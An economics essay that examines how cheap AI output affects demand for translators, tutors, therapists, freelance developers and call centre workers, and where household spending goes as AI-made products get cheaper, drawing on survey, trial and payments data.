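*Translators are losing jobs to AI that produces "consistently mediocre results"* (Hult, 2026) cites rates of 15 to 30 cents a word for human translation and 5 to 15 cents for post-editing, in which a person corrects an AI draft. At those rates, a 10,000-word document costs $1,500 to $3,000 to translate and $500 to $1,500 to post-edit. Unedited output from GPT-6 Astra costs about a dollar for the same document. At the midpoint of each range, a translator has to post-edit 2.25 times as fast as they translate to earn the same hourly income.

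Translators were losing work before ChatGPT. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) found that translator employment declined in the parts of the United States where people used Google Translate more. AI Directory, summarizing a Financial Times article, reports that translators' share of American employment has fallen almost 20 percent from its peak and that their typical wage is now below the economy-wide average. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that the numbers of writing and translation jobs and active freelancers both fell after ChatGPT's launch. Jobs fell faster, so the remaining freelancers faced more competition for each one.

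In a survey by Britain's Society of Authors, cited in *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026), 36 percent of translators said they had lost work to AI. In January 2026, the French arm of the romance publisher Harlequin stopped using many of its translators and switched to AI with freelance post-editors, Publishers Weekly reports. But *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes a splitting market, in which cheap translation is under threat while demand for linguists in technical jobs is healthy.

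The clearest measurement of new use also comes from translation. An early AI feature that translated eBay listings increased exports by 17.5 percent, according to research cited by Fortune (2026). Hardly any seller would have hired a translator for a used camera listing, so the feature took little work from translators and let buyers find goods whose listings they couldn't read before.

### Tutoring

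Intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per student a year. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that an AI tutor costs about $15, but most students in the paper's trial hardly used it.

The trial covered 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use the math-practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which provided hints and questions but no answers. Students worked in daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, which they had to attend anyway. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching and software without an AI tutor.

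Students in the chosen grades gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year in math, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Good human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, which would move the same student to the 62nd. In the blog post *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy founder Sal Khan emphasizes a higher estimate of 0.14 for a full year of active participation. But Khan Academy practice without AI produces similar gains, so the AI tutor may have added nothing.

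Ninety-six percent of students tried Khanmigo at least once. After that, the typical student wrote to it on about a third of practice days, and in just 17 percent of sessions that included a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, and only 14.5 percent of messages contained a math question or a step of reasoning.

Neither price nor lack of time can explain this, since the software was free to students and the school had set aside time for it. Low quality is also unlikely to be the reason. Oreopoulos and Low cite a British study in which students did at least as well with AI-drafted tutoring, checked by an expert, as with human tutoring. The website in that study opened a chat whenever a student's answer revealed a misunderstanding. For most of the Tennessee trial, students had to click an icon to open Khanmigo, and those who were lost often didn't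 know what to ask. A human tutor can notice that a student is stuck, which is part of what a school pays for.

The Tennessee result is not unusual. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring program in which students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although the schools expected two 30-minute sessions. By contrast, adults and students who choose to ask ChatGPT for help send it more than a billion questions a week.

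The students in the trial had no human tutors to replace, and a teacher or specialist still led each session. AI is more likely to replace human homework help. Chegg, which sold students answers written by human experts, cut 45 percent of its staff in October 2025 and blamed AI and reduced traffic from Google.

### Health and legal advice

OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health, and that seven in ten of these conversations took place outside normal clinic hours. A person asking about a rash at midnight might otherwise have waited, looked it up or gone to an emergency room. Nobody seems to have measured how this has changed the number of visits to doctors. Visits could rise or fall, since a chatbot can reassure some people and alarm others.

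An AI model that can identify a medical condition does not always help a patient do so. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and what to do. The models named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time when given the descriptions directly. People who consulted the models did so less than 35 percent of the time, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Some left out important symptoms, and others didn't pick the right suggestion from the model's reply. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions. But a similar difficulty arose in Tennessee, where the tutor also depended on the user to explain the problem.

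The scope for new use is especially large in law. American lawyers often charge $300 an hour or more. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got too little legal help or none for 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems. If these people ask a chatbot about an eviction notice, lawyers lose almost no business.

Some people who draft a contract with AI may then hire a lawyer to check it and take responsibility for it. In Chin and colleagues' data, corporate and contract law's share of all Upwork posts rose by 0.49 percentage points between early 2025 and early 2026, and immigration law's share rose by 0.41 points. However, Chin and colleagues don't show why these shares rose, and a change in immigration policy could also explain the increase for immigration law.

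### Companionship and emotional support

Most companionship has always been unpaid, so a chatbot that provides it is more likely to replace time spent with friends, watching television or alone than a paid human service. Common Sense Media (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers and found that 72 percent had used an AI companion at least once and 52 percent used one regularly. The survey counted general chatbots used for personal conversation as companions. About 80 percent of users spent more time with real friends than with AI companions.

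*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2025) found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The long-term effect is less clear. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reported a four-week experiment with 981 people, in which the heaviest users reported more loneliness and less time with other people. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't prove that the chatbots kept them from their friends.

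A session with a human therapist in the United States often costs $100 to $200, while a chatbot is free or costs perhaps $20 a month. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults. Symptoms fell by about half among users with depression, a much larger improvement than in the comparison group, which was on a waiting list. The trial therefore shows that Therabot was better than no treatment, which is what many people would otherwise get, but not that it could replace a therapist. Staff also monitored the conversations for safety, which adds a labor cost that ordinary chatbots avoid.

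### Made-to-order software

A small program of 2,000 lines is about 20,000 tokens, which cost a dollar at GPT-6 Astra's price. Even ten attempts would cost only $10. A business that wants a booking page or a tool to sort invoices can get a first version for much less than an average freelance job costs.

Lovable, whose product builds websites and apps from a written description, told TechCrunch in November 2025 that it had nearly 8 million users, who were starting 100,000 new projects a day. Freelancer.com's clients post about 3,000 jobs of all kinds a day. Even if users abandon 95 percent of Lovable's projects, the remaining 5,000 a day would outnumber those posts, so most of the projects must be ones nobody would have hired a freelancer to build.

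The freelance data show a large change in what clients buy. Chin and colleagues measured each category's share of Upwork posts in the first half of 2025 and again a year later.

| Category | Change in share of posts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Mobile apps | +2.27 |
| Testing | +0.58 |
| Scripts and small utilities | −0.35 |
| Web and mobile design | −0.68 |
| Web development | −1.98 |

The gains and losses in each category's share of Upwork posts nearly cancel out. Websites and short scripts are the easiest things for a beginner to make with AI, and clients now ask for them less. Clients may be building a first version themselves and then paying someone to turn it into a phone app or find its faults. If so, AI is replacing one part of the job and increasing demand for another. But total posts on Upwork had been falling, so even a category that gained share may have gained few jobs.

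### Customer service

When someone phones a bank, the bank decides whether a person or a machine answers. The caller doesn't pay for the call and can't choose the cheaper option, so the spread of AI in phone service reflects what companies want to spend and is only weak evidence of what customers prefer. *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?* puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a human agent and pennies with AI.

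Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* uses the firm's worldwide jobs data to show that call center employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The latest eight quarters are the only ones of the 70 since 2009 with fewer jobs than a year earlier. The timing fits AI, but the decline could also be a correction after companies hired heavily during the pandemic. It is also small for a service whose cost has supposedly dropped by more than 90 percent.

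The call center industry is still growing in the Philippines, one of the largest providers of this work. The country's industry association says that contact center and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times, though that figure includes back-office jobs such as bookkeeping. This growth is compatible with a worldwide decline that began in rich countries. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested to Fortune that AI makes it easier to trade labor across borders by reducing language barriers. American call centers could then lose jobs both to AI and to Filipino workers who use it.

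Whether the growth lasts depends on how many more calls people make when calls become cheaper to handle. Research cited by Fortune found that an AI tool raised workers' hourly productivity by 14 percent on average. A call center with that gain would need about 12 percent fewer hours of work to handle the same number of calls. Calls would have to increase by 14 percent to keep everyone employed.

Other evidence points to slower growth or modest losses. South Africa's outsourcing industry has created about 200,000 jobs since 2006 and was aiming for 500,000 by 2030. Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *BPO sector unlikely to reach 500 000 jobs target* that it now expects to add only about 150,000. American customer service job postings are about 10 percent below their pre-pandemic level, while postings for all jobs are above theirs, according to Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job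 Market*. Some cuts don't appear in a company's own employment figures. HCAMag's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* describes how Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced AI and then cut back an arrangement with an offshore contractor, eliminating hundreds of jobs without a formal layoff at the bank.

### Does the price of a shirt fall?

AI can design a shirt, but it can't grow the cotton, sew the seams or deliver the package. If design accounts for $1 of the price of a $20 shirt, free design would cut the price by at most 5 percent, which few shoppers would notice.

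Free design matters much more for small batches, because a design is a first-copy cost, paid once regardless of how many shirts are printed. Suppose a designer charges $300 and each shirt costs $12 to print. Design adds $1 per shirt in a batch of 300, but $30 per shirt in a batch of ten for a family reunion, bringing the cost of each to $42. With free design, each shirt in the small batch costs $12, or 71 percent less. A printing company that makes shirts one at a time can then offer thousands of designs without paying for stock, and make money even on a design that sells only once.

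AI should fill online shops with new designs for shirts, mugs and posters, and probably already has. Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and custom goods, lets sellers use AI designs if they disclose it. But no big marketplace seems to have published how many of its physical products have AI designs or how well those products sell, so nobody can compare their share of listings with their share of sales, as researchers have done for books.

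AI may affect physical goods more through selling than through design. The eBay translations increased exports without making any product cheaper to manufacture. Fiverr owns AutoDS, which sells online shopkeepers software that includes AI tools for writing shop content. In the third quarter of 2026, strong sales at AutoDS helped raise Fiverr's services revenue by 3.4 percent, while its freelance marketplace revenue fell by almost a quarter.

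## Where does the money go when synthetic products get cheaper?

When AI makes a product cheaper, people usually use more of it, but they may spend less on it in total and more on other things. As food and factory goods got cheaper over the past century, a growing share of spending went to services that machines couldn't provide, such as health care. Cheaper books, songs and videos won't free much money, because households already spend so little on them. The average American household spent $78,535 in 2024, including $125 on reading, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026).

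### More pictures for less money

A household that buys ten pictures at $10 each spends $100. If the price falls to $1 and the household buys 50, it gets five times as many pictures for half the money.

Total spending on the pictures rises or falls depending on the elasticity of substitution, ε. If a product's price falls 1 percent relative to everything else, people buy about ε percent more of it relative to everything else. When ε is constant, spending changes like this:

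new relative spending = old relative spending × (new relative price / old relative price)^(1 − ε)

Relative spending is the money spent on the product divided by the money spent on everything else. Suppose a household spends $10 of every $100 on a product, so relative spending is 10/90, or 0.111. The product's price then falls 90 percent while other prices stay the same. If ε is 2, the exponent is −1, so relative spending rises tenfold to 1.11. The product's share of the budget is then 1.11/2.11, or 52.6 percent.

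| Elasticity of substitution | Relative spending after the price cut | Share of budget | Amount bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.035 | 3.4% | 3.4 times as much |
| 1 | 0.111 | 10% | 10 times as much |
| 2 | 1.11 | 52.6% | 53 times as much |

People buy more of the product in every row, but its share of their budget grows only if ε is above 1.

For a product that takes up little of people's budgets, ε is about the same size as the ordinary elasticity of demand. The commissioned anime portraits in China have an elasticity of about −1.9, so they would belong near the bottom row.

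No product can stay in that row as its price falls to zero. Under the formula, people would eventually spend their whole budget on it, but they would run out of time to use it before then, and a free product brings in no money from its users.

### Light, computers and televisions

The response to a falling price can change over time, as the history of artificial light shows. Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, estimate that the price of artificial light in Britain fell 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, while total use rose 40,000-fold. They also give figures for the nineteenth century, so we can calculate the changes in the twentieth.

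| Period | Fall in price | Rise in use | Change in spending, after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 to 1900 | About 30-fold | 500-fold | About 17 times as much |
| 1900 to 2000 | About 100-fold | 80-fold | About a fifth less |

In the nineteenth century, cheaper light reached people who had spent their evenings in near darkness. Many poor households couldn't afford gas pipes, but from the 1860s they could buy kerosene lamps. Fouquet and Pearson estimate that the elasticity of demand reached −1.7 by the 1890s and then fell rapidly. Britain spent no more on light in 2000 than in 1900, although it had more people and they were much richer.

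Fouquet and Pearson doubt Tsao and Waide's proposal that people spend a roughly constant share of their income on light. Figures for the twentieth century support their doubt, since a constant share would have meant much higher spending by 2000 than the figures show.

Demand for synthetic products may change as demand for light did. Most people have never bought a made-to-order picture, so that market could resemble the market for light in 1850. Ready-made songs are closer to light in 2000, because subscribers already have far more than they can play.

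*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that the share of American businesses' income that goes to pay for computers also rose and then fell. It went from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since dropped to 3.0 percent, even though a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The formula predicts this pattern when ε is below 1.

However, a new use can push spending up again. In a June 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the H100, an AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips were available. An hour of computing became worth more as AI models improved.

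Official price indices show similar collapses in consumer electronics. Between 1998 and 2018, the American index for televisions fell by more than 90 percent, while the indices for hospital services and college tuition roughly tripled. The television index treats a sharper picture at the same price as a price cut, so shop prices fell by much less. Price indices are less suited to made-to-order AI work. If someone who would never have paid an artist $100 makes a picture for four cents, the index has no earlier purchase to compare it with.

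### Why health care takes more of the budget

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol explained why some services get more expensive even though they take no more work to provide. Suppose an illustrator makes one picture an hour, a guitar teacher gives one lesson an hour, and both charge $30. Software then lets the illustrator make ten pictures an hour. If both still earn $30 an hour, a picture now costs $3, and a lesson costs as much as ten pictures instead of one.

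If people used to spend equally on pictures and lessons, and ε is 0.5, lessons now take 76 percent of what they spend on the two. This is Baumol's cost disease, in which the service that is hard to automate takes a growing share of spending because everything else has become cheaper to produce.

A price cut also leaves people with more money, and as people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their budgets on food and a larger share on things like restaurants and education. Economists call this an income effect. The substitution formula leaves it out because it assumes that rich and poor people divide their budgets in the same way.

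Income effects may matter more than relative prices. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas cites a 2021 study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than 75 percent of the historical shift between farming, manufacturing and services to income effects. About 40 percent of American workers worked in farming in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent do now, although Americans eat at least as much as they did then.

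Health care fits this account well. It grew from about 5 percent of the American economy in 1960 to about 18 percent in 2024, though an older population and new treatments explain part of the rise. Households put 7.9 percent of their own spending toward health care in 2024, including insurance premiums, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025). Health care is about a sixth of all consumer spending when payments by insurers and government programs are included, based on official figures republished by Wealth in America.

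Education takes only 2 percent of household budgets, partly because taxes pay for most schools. The official category closest to live events is fees and admissions, which also includes expenses such as club memberships. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, households spent an average of $935 on it in 2024, nearly as much as the $965 they spent on audio and video equipment and services.

Cheaper content can free only a little money because households spend little on it. If AI cut the price of everything in the reading, audio and video categories by 90 percent, the average household would save about $980 a year, or 1.2 percent of its spending. The real saving will be much smaller, because AI doesn't build televisions and streaming subscriptions haven't become 90 percent cheaper. A 10 percent cut in the cost of health care would save about $620, more than five times as much as a 90 percent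 cut in the cost of reading.

Cheaper content alone therefore won't change most household budgets. AI could change them much more by cutting the cost of services such as medicine.

### Will people pay for other people?

Cheap content can increase demand for its complements, such as concert tickets, and Shapiro expects the money to move to the complements that are scarce. Many mobile games are already free and make money from status or a sense of community, and the biggest YouTubers earn more from snacks, merchandise, courses and events than from their videos. A media company that only sells advertising around its shows would miss this money, so Shapiro advises companies to own the products and events.

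Imas, who works at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, predicts more broadly that as automated products get cheaper and people get richer, more of their spending will go to the "relational sector". In this sector, which includes teachers, nurses, therapists and waiters as well as artists, a person's involvement is part of what the customer is buying. Starbucks tried running its cafes with fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake, and is hiring more baristas per store.

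Rich households already spend a larger share of their budgets on education, entertainment and eating out. In 2022, the top fifth of American households by income spent 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, but the gap was wider in these categories. Status may also steer spending toward human-made goods. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, being the only copy raised the value of a human-made art print by 44 percent, but raised the value of an AI-made one by only 21 percent. People seem to assume that anyone could make another copy of an AI picture.

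Trammell sets out the case for this prediction, and then argues against it, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). In his example, K is the amount of machine-made goods a person has, L is the amount of human work they buy, and their satisfaction is

10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

In a simple model, machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction, and human work can provide only one. The supply of human work (L) stays at 1, while the supply of machine-made goods (K) keeps growing. The price of each depends on how much satisfaction a little more of it would bring. Human work then takes 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5, and 99 percent when K is 10. People with even a mild taste for human work could therefore spend nearly all their money on it once they have enough of everything else.

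Trammell doubts that people will ever have enough, because inventors keep adding new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would soon own all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, their descendants bought cars and smartphones. Arts, entertainment and recreation together make up only 1.1 percent of the American economy, slightly less than mining.

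Time is another obstacle, since people may skip a human performance, even a free one, if machine-made entertainment becomes much better. Money can also go to scarce things that involve little human work, such as beachfront land and patented drugs, or to contests like advertising and lawsuits, where each side spends more because the other does.

Imas replies that performers are the wrong test. AI could take over a doctor's paperwork while patients still pay for a person to explain the diagnosis. The sectors Imas has in mind employ nearly 50 million Americans, so a shift in spending toward them would be large even if singers never got a bigger share. But much of what people now pay a doctor or teacher for is skill, and nobody knows how much they would still pay for human contact if a machine had the same skill. Imas told Patel that economists lack basic data on how consumers respond to prices,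 and proposed asking people what they would pay for the same service with and without a human involved.

Trammell has the better argument about the very long run, because today's rich can't buy things that nobody has invented. Over the next decade or so, Imas's prediction seems more likely to hold for care and teaching, where customers want trust and attention as well as information. It is weaker for background music and stock pictures, where buyers already accept AI.

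All of this depends on people having money to spend. A family that saves $500 a year on cheaper services is worse off if one of its members loses $5,000 in pay. Imas points out that the automation of telephone exchanges between 1920 and 1940 pushed many operators into lower-paying jobs. If the gains from AI go mainly to shareholders in AI companies, spending could move toward private chefs and rare art without most people buying more human services. Imas also expects the shift to work best in rich countries, and worries about poorer ones that depend on exporting cheap goods.

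### What households pay for AI

Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026) estimates from payments data that about 3 percent of the bank's customer households pay for AI services. The median paying household spent $20 in February 2026, 10.4 percent more than a year earlier. About 60 percent of paying households spent $20 or less, and 7 percent spent more than $100.

Households earning more than $125,000 were the most likely to pay, but median spending was growing more than twice as fast among those earning $75,000 to $125,000. Younger adults were more likely to pay than people in their forties and fifties.

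If paying households spent an average of $20 a month on AI subscriptions, that would come to about $7 a year when averaged across all the bank's customer households. Even at $60 a month, it would be about $22 a year. Total household spending averaged $81,905 in 2025, up 4.3 percent from the year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026).

The 3 percent may be too low. In a March 2026 survey of American AI users, described below, a quarter said they had a paid subscription, which would be about 14 percent of adults. The survey may overstate the share, since some respondents presumably meant an account their employer pays for, and people who take online surveys may use AI more than most. But the bank identifies AI companies by name, so it could miss subscriptions that people buy through Apple's app store or as part of a larger bundle.

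Spending is growing quickly from this low level. PNC's *Consumer Health Check* (2026) reports that the bank's customers spent 150 percent more on generative AI subscriptions in January than a year earlier.

So far, people don't seem to be canceling entertainment subscriptions to pay for AI. Bank of America Institute's *Consumers subscribe to more spending* (2026) finds that spending on non-utility subscriptions rose 7.7 percent in the year to July, and that streaming services and large retailers accounted for most of the increase. The category that includes AI, along with newspapers, magazines and audiobooks, made up only 7 percent of subscription spending. It grew fastest, by 61 percent among people born after 1995.

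The evidence on entertainment as a whole is less consistent. MediaPost's *Consumer Media Outlays Grow Even While Essential Costs Climb* cites Bank of America data showing that entertainment's share of household spending rose every year from 2023 to 2025. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that entertainment spending fell 0.7 percent in 2024, while spending on reading rose 6.8 percent. The bureau's entertainment category includes pets, which cost the average household $880 that year, so it is a poor measure of media spending. Neither source shows media spending collapsing as spending on recorded music did after Napster.

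### Who receives it

Who gets the money depends on whether people make things for themselves or for an audience. When people make songs for themselves, the companies behind the AI models get most of the money. AI music tools already take in more than AI songs seem to earn from streaming. When creators compete for an audience, platforms and advertising sellers do well, because cheap production leaves creators competing mainly on promotion, as the makers of Chinese AI micro-dramas do.

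Creators can still keep a good share of each sale when customers buy a work directly, as with self-published e-books, but most AI-heavy books sell few copies.

Model makers collect only a small part of what their products are worth to users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, put worldwide consumer revenue from the main AI tools at $14.2 billion in 2025. This seems to come from a mid-2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner, so it is only a rough guide. The same study estimates that Americans alone got $116 billion a year of consumer surplus from the tools in mid-2025. On those figures, users received at least 89 percent of the combined total.

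Competition probably helps explain why companies don't charge more. The study found no clear difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI, and the typical user had two such products. Someone who can switch to a similar free chatbot has little reason to pay a high price.

### What would people want for giving up AI?

To estimate consumer surplus from products that are mostly free, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American AI users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for money. Each person saw one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers used about 1,900 answers from the March 2026 survey to estimate how many people would turn down each amount. They then calculated the average amount people would want for giving up AI, counting anyone who wanted more than $500 as $500.

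| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The last row is the average value multiplied by the number of users and by 12 months. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* updates this figure to $183 billion for July 2026. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so all of the latest growth came from new users. Collis had earlier used the same approach to estimate $97 billion for 2024.

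The average value users place on AI is far above the median. Half of users would accept less than $12 to give it up for a month. If everyone valued it as much as the median user does, the total in March would have been about $16 billion a year instead of $172 billion.

A small group accounts for much of the difference. About 12 percent of people turned down even the $500 offer, and counted at $500 each, they contribute $60 of the $124.50 average. The published average and median imply that the fitted curve puts this group closer to 18 percent, which would raise its contribution to almost $90. The curve may therefore overstate how many people value AI that highly. But the $500 limit could make the average too low, because some of these people might want thousands of dollars.

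The offers were also hypothetical. People may say they would refuse $100 to give up ChatGPT for a month but accept it if the offer were real. This bias should be similar in each survey, so the growth between July 2025 and March 2026 is more reliable than the totals.

Most of this surplus probably doesn't come from synthetic entertainment. About 84 percent of users used AI to look for information, while 36 percent used it for pictures, audio or video. People who used it for information or technical help valued it more, but there was no significant difference for those who used it for writing or multimedia. Nearly half of the people surveyed used AI for work, so part of the benefit may be easier or faster work.

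GDP misses most of this value because it adds up what people and organizations pay for goods and services. A $20 subscription adds $20 to consumer spending even if the subscriber would have paid $200, and a free account adds nothing. Someone who used to pay an artist $100 for a portrait worth $120 to them got $20 of surplus. If they now spend four cents to make a portrait worth only $80 to them, their surplus rises to almost $80, while the recorded sale falls from $100 to four cents.

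Brynjolfsson and several colleagues have proposed a supplementary measure, GDP-B, that adds the benefits people get from free and new goods. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate how much AI the United States produces, using the prices that AI companies charge developers to adjust for quality. If the price of a given quality of AI falls by half and the companies' revenue stays the same, customers are getting twice as much AI. This adjustment makes the estimate of production more accurate, but it doesn't show how much a user would miss a free chatbot.
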